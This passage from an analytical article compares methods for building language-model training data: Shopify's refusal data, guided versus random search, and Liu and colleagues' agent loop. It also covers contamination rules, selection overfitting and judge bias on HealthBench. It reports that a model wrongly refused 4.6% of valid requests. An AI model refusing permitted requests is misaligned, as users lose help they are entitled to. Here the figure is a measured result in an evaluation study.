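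The score for this skill rose from 0.619 to 0.798. Merging the sources without the judges gave 0.762, so if the scores are comparable, about four-fifths of the gain came from adding refusals rather than from the judges. After a manual check, Shopify reports that the model handled 86.3% of refusals correctly and wrongly refused 4.6% of valid requests. These are the company's own figures, and it does not give the size of the test set. Shopify describes feeding new production traffic into each later round but gives no scores for successive rounds, so its account is better evidence for cleaning the data carefully once than for repeating the process.

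### Guided search and random search

Peng and colleagues tested whether error analysis helps a developer choose the next change by comparing guided candidates with random ones. Starting from the round 23 dataset, they built eight candidates in each of three ways. In the guided version, a language model classified the failures and proposed changes, and researchers took part in the decisions. The two random versions drew changes from a menu without access to earlier scores. One menu contained only changes known by round 23, and the other included later discoveries. They trained a fresh adapter on each candidate.

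| Search | Best of eight | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 62.95% | 62.13% | 0.53 |
| Random, changes known by round 23 | 62.73% | 62.24% | 0.39 |
| Random, including later discoveries | 62.64% | 62.35% | 0.29 |

Guided search found the best candidate but had the lowest average. A lead as large as its best candidate had over those of the other versions would arise by chance about half the time. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which would put the best candidate at 62.9% for guided search and 62.8% for each of the random versions. The wider spread of the guided candidates is therefore enough to explain why the best of them scored higher. With only eight candidates per version, the comparison could still have missed a modest benefit from guidance.

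Liu and colleagues found something similar on one of two models. Their agent first builds a menu of datasets, generation methods, mixtures and training settings. In each round, a language model proposes several combinations, and a statistical model trained on earlier results picks one to try. When random combinations replaced the language model's proposals, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 45.3 to 44.0 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 53.8 to 50.2 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Without the menu and the ready-made program that executes it, the scores fell much further, to 34.5 and 40.3. A sound menu and working code therefore seem to matter more than clever choices from the menu. However, the statistical model still used past scores to choose among the random combinations, so the search was not entirely random.

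In their main results, Liu and colleagues compare their method with two other agent systems, AutoTrainess and the PostTrainBench set-up. All three used the same agent model, and each had one graphics processor and 20 hours.

| Target model | Agent model | PostTrainBench set-up | AutoTrainess | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.1 | 45.1 | 45.3 |
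| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.4 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8 | 38.4 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | 17.6 | 38.4 | 47.5 |

The comparison is fair in terms of hours, but both rivals also revise their data after seeing scores, so it compares one kind of loop with another. The size of the lead depends heavily on a few failures. In the second row, both rivals scored zero on function calling, while the new method scored 93%. This benchmark accounts for 15.5 of the 25.7 points between the new method and AutoTrainess. All the trained models remained well below Qwen's official versions, which scored 59.7 and 69.5, though Qwen's developer had a much larger budget.

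All three systems had to follow the same contamination rules, which barred benchmark questions, answers and reworded versions from the training data and from the prompts that generate it. Liu and colleagues' program also automated some of the checks. It rejected medical examples that contained the benchmark's official grading criteria, and kept the questions used to find errors apart from those used for ordinary training.

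The rules don't prevent overfitting through selection. During the search, the program scored every candidate on half of the questions in most of the target benchmarks, and the final score covered the full benchmarks. Comparing the two scores gives a rough idea of the effect. In the worst of the four runs, the score fell from 48.3 during the search to 47.5 on the full set, which implies about 46.7 on the unseen half. In the other three runs, the scores on the two halves differed by less than half a point. With 8 to 17 candidates per run, the agents had little opportunity to exploit the questions.

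### Tasks with and without checkable answers

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which a program can compare the answer with a known one, so a biased judge can spoil the training data but can't inflate the final score. In *LoopTool*, for instance, Qwen3-32B both wrote the new examples and judged them, but it didn't grade the final test. That test, BFCL, checks function calls against correct ones or runs them.

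A developer can also use known answers to test the judge. It could take training conversations with verified facts, plant wrong answers in 100 of them, and count how many of these the judge corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Suppose the judge corrects 90% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. A dataset of 2,000 conversations with 200 wrong answers would end up with 110. If it started with only 80 wrong answers, it would end up with 104, so the judge would have made the dataset worse.

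Even then, the check covers only the part with a known answer. Liu and colleagues give a Correction example about two objects of different mass falling on the Moon. The final choice is correct and passed the check, but the explanation describes the gravitational force on the two objects as the same "in terms of acceleration", which confuses force with acceleration. A model trained on the example learns this wording along with the correct choice.

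HealthBench, a set of medical questions with free-form answers, is the only one of the paper's six benchmarks that needs a judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The results look different when HealthBench is separated from the other five. The table compares the full method with three simpler versions, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent model.

| Version | 1.7B: five checkable benchmarks | 1.7B: HealthBench | 4B: five checkable benchmarks | 4B: HealthBench |
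|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.8 | 22.7 | 59.1 | 26.9 |
| Random proposals | 50.2 | 13.4 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| Language model's confidence decides which proposal to try | 46.2 | 15.4 | 59.5 | 14.2 |
| Language model sees the full, unsorted history | 49.3 | 13.8 | 54.8 | 15.3 |

On HealthBench, the full method scores at least five points higher in all six comparisons. On the checkable benchmarks, it scores slightly lower in two of the six. The medical answers may really have improved more, since the judge followed written criteria and the other benchmarks may have offered less room for improvement. Another possible explanation is that the judge rewarded a change in style. Telling these explanations apart would require medical experts' grades of the same answers.

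Preference leakage is also possible when GPT-5.4 is the agent, because it writes some of the training data and belongs to the same family as the judge. The scores show no sign of this, since models trained by the GPT-5.4 agent scored 15.2 and 22.6 on HealthBench, lower than those trained by the DeepSeek agent. But the agents also chose different data, which could hide a small bias.

Open-ended chat seldom has a reference answer. The gains from Refine-n-Judge, for example, are based on the preferences of language models. The equal-budget comparison is most needed for such tasks, where it would require people to grade answers from both the loop and the static dataset without knowing which was which.
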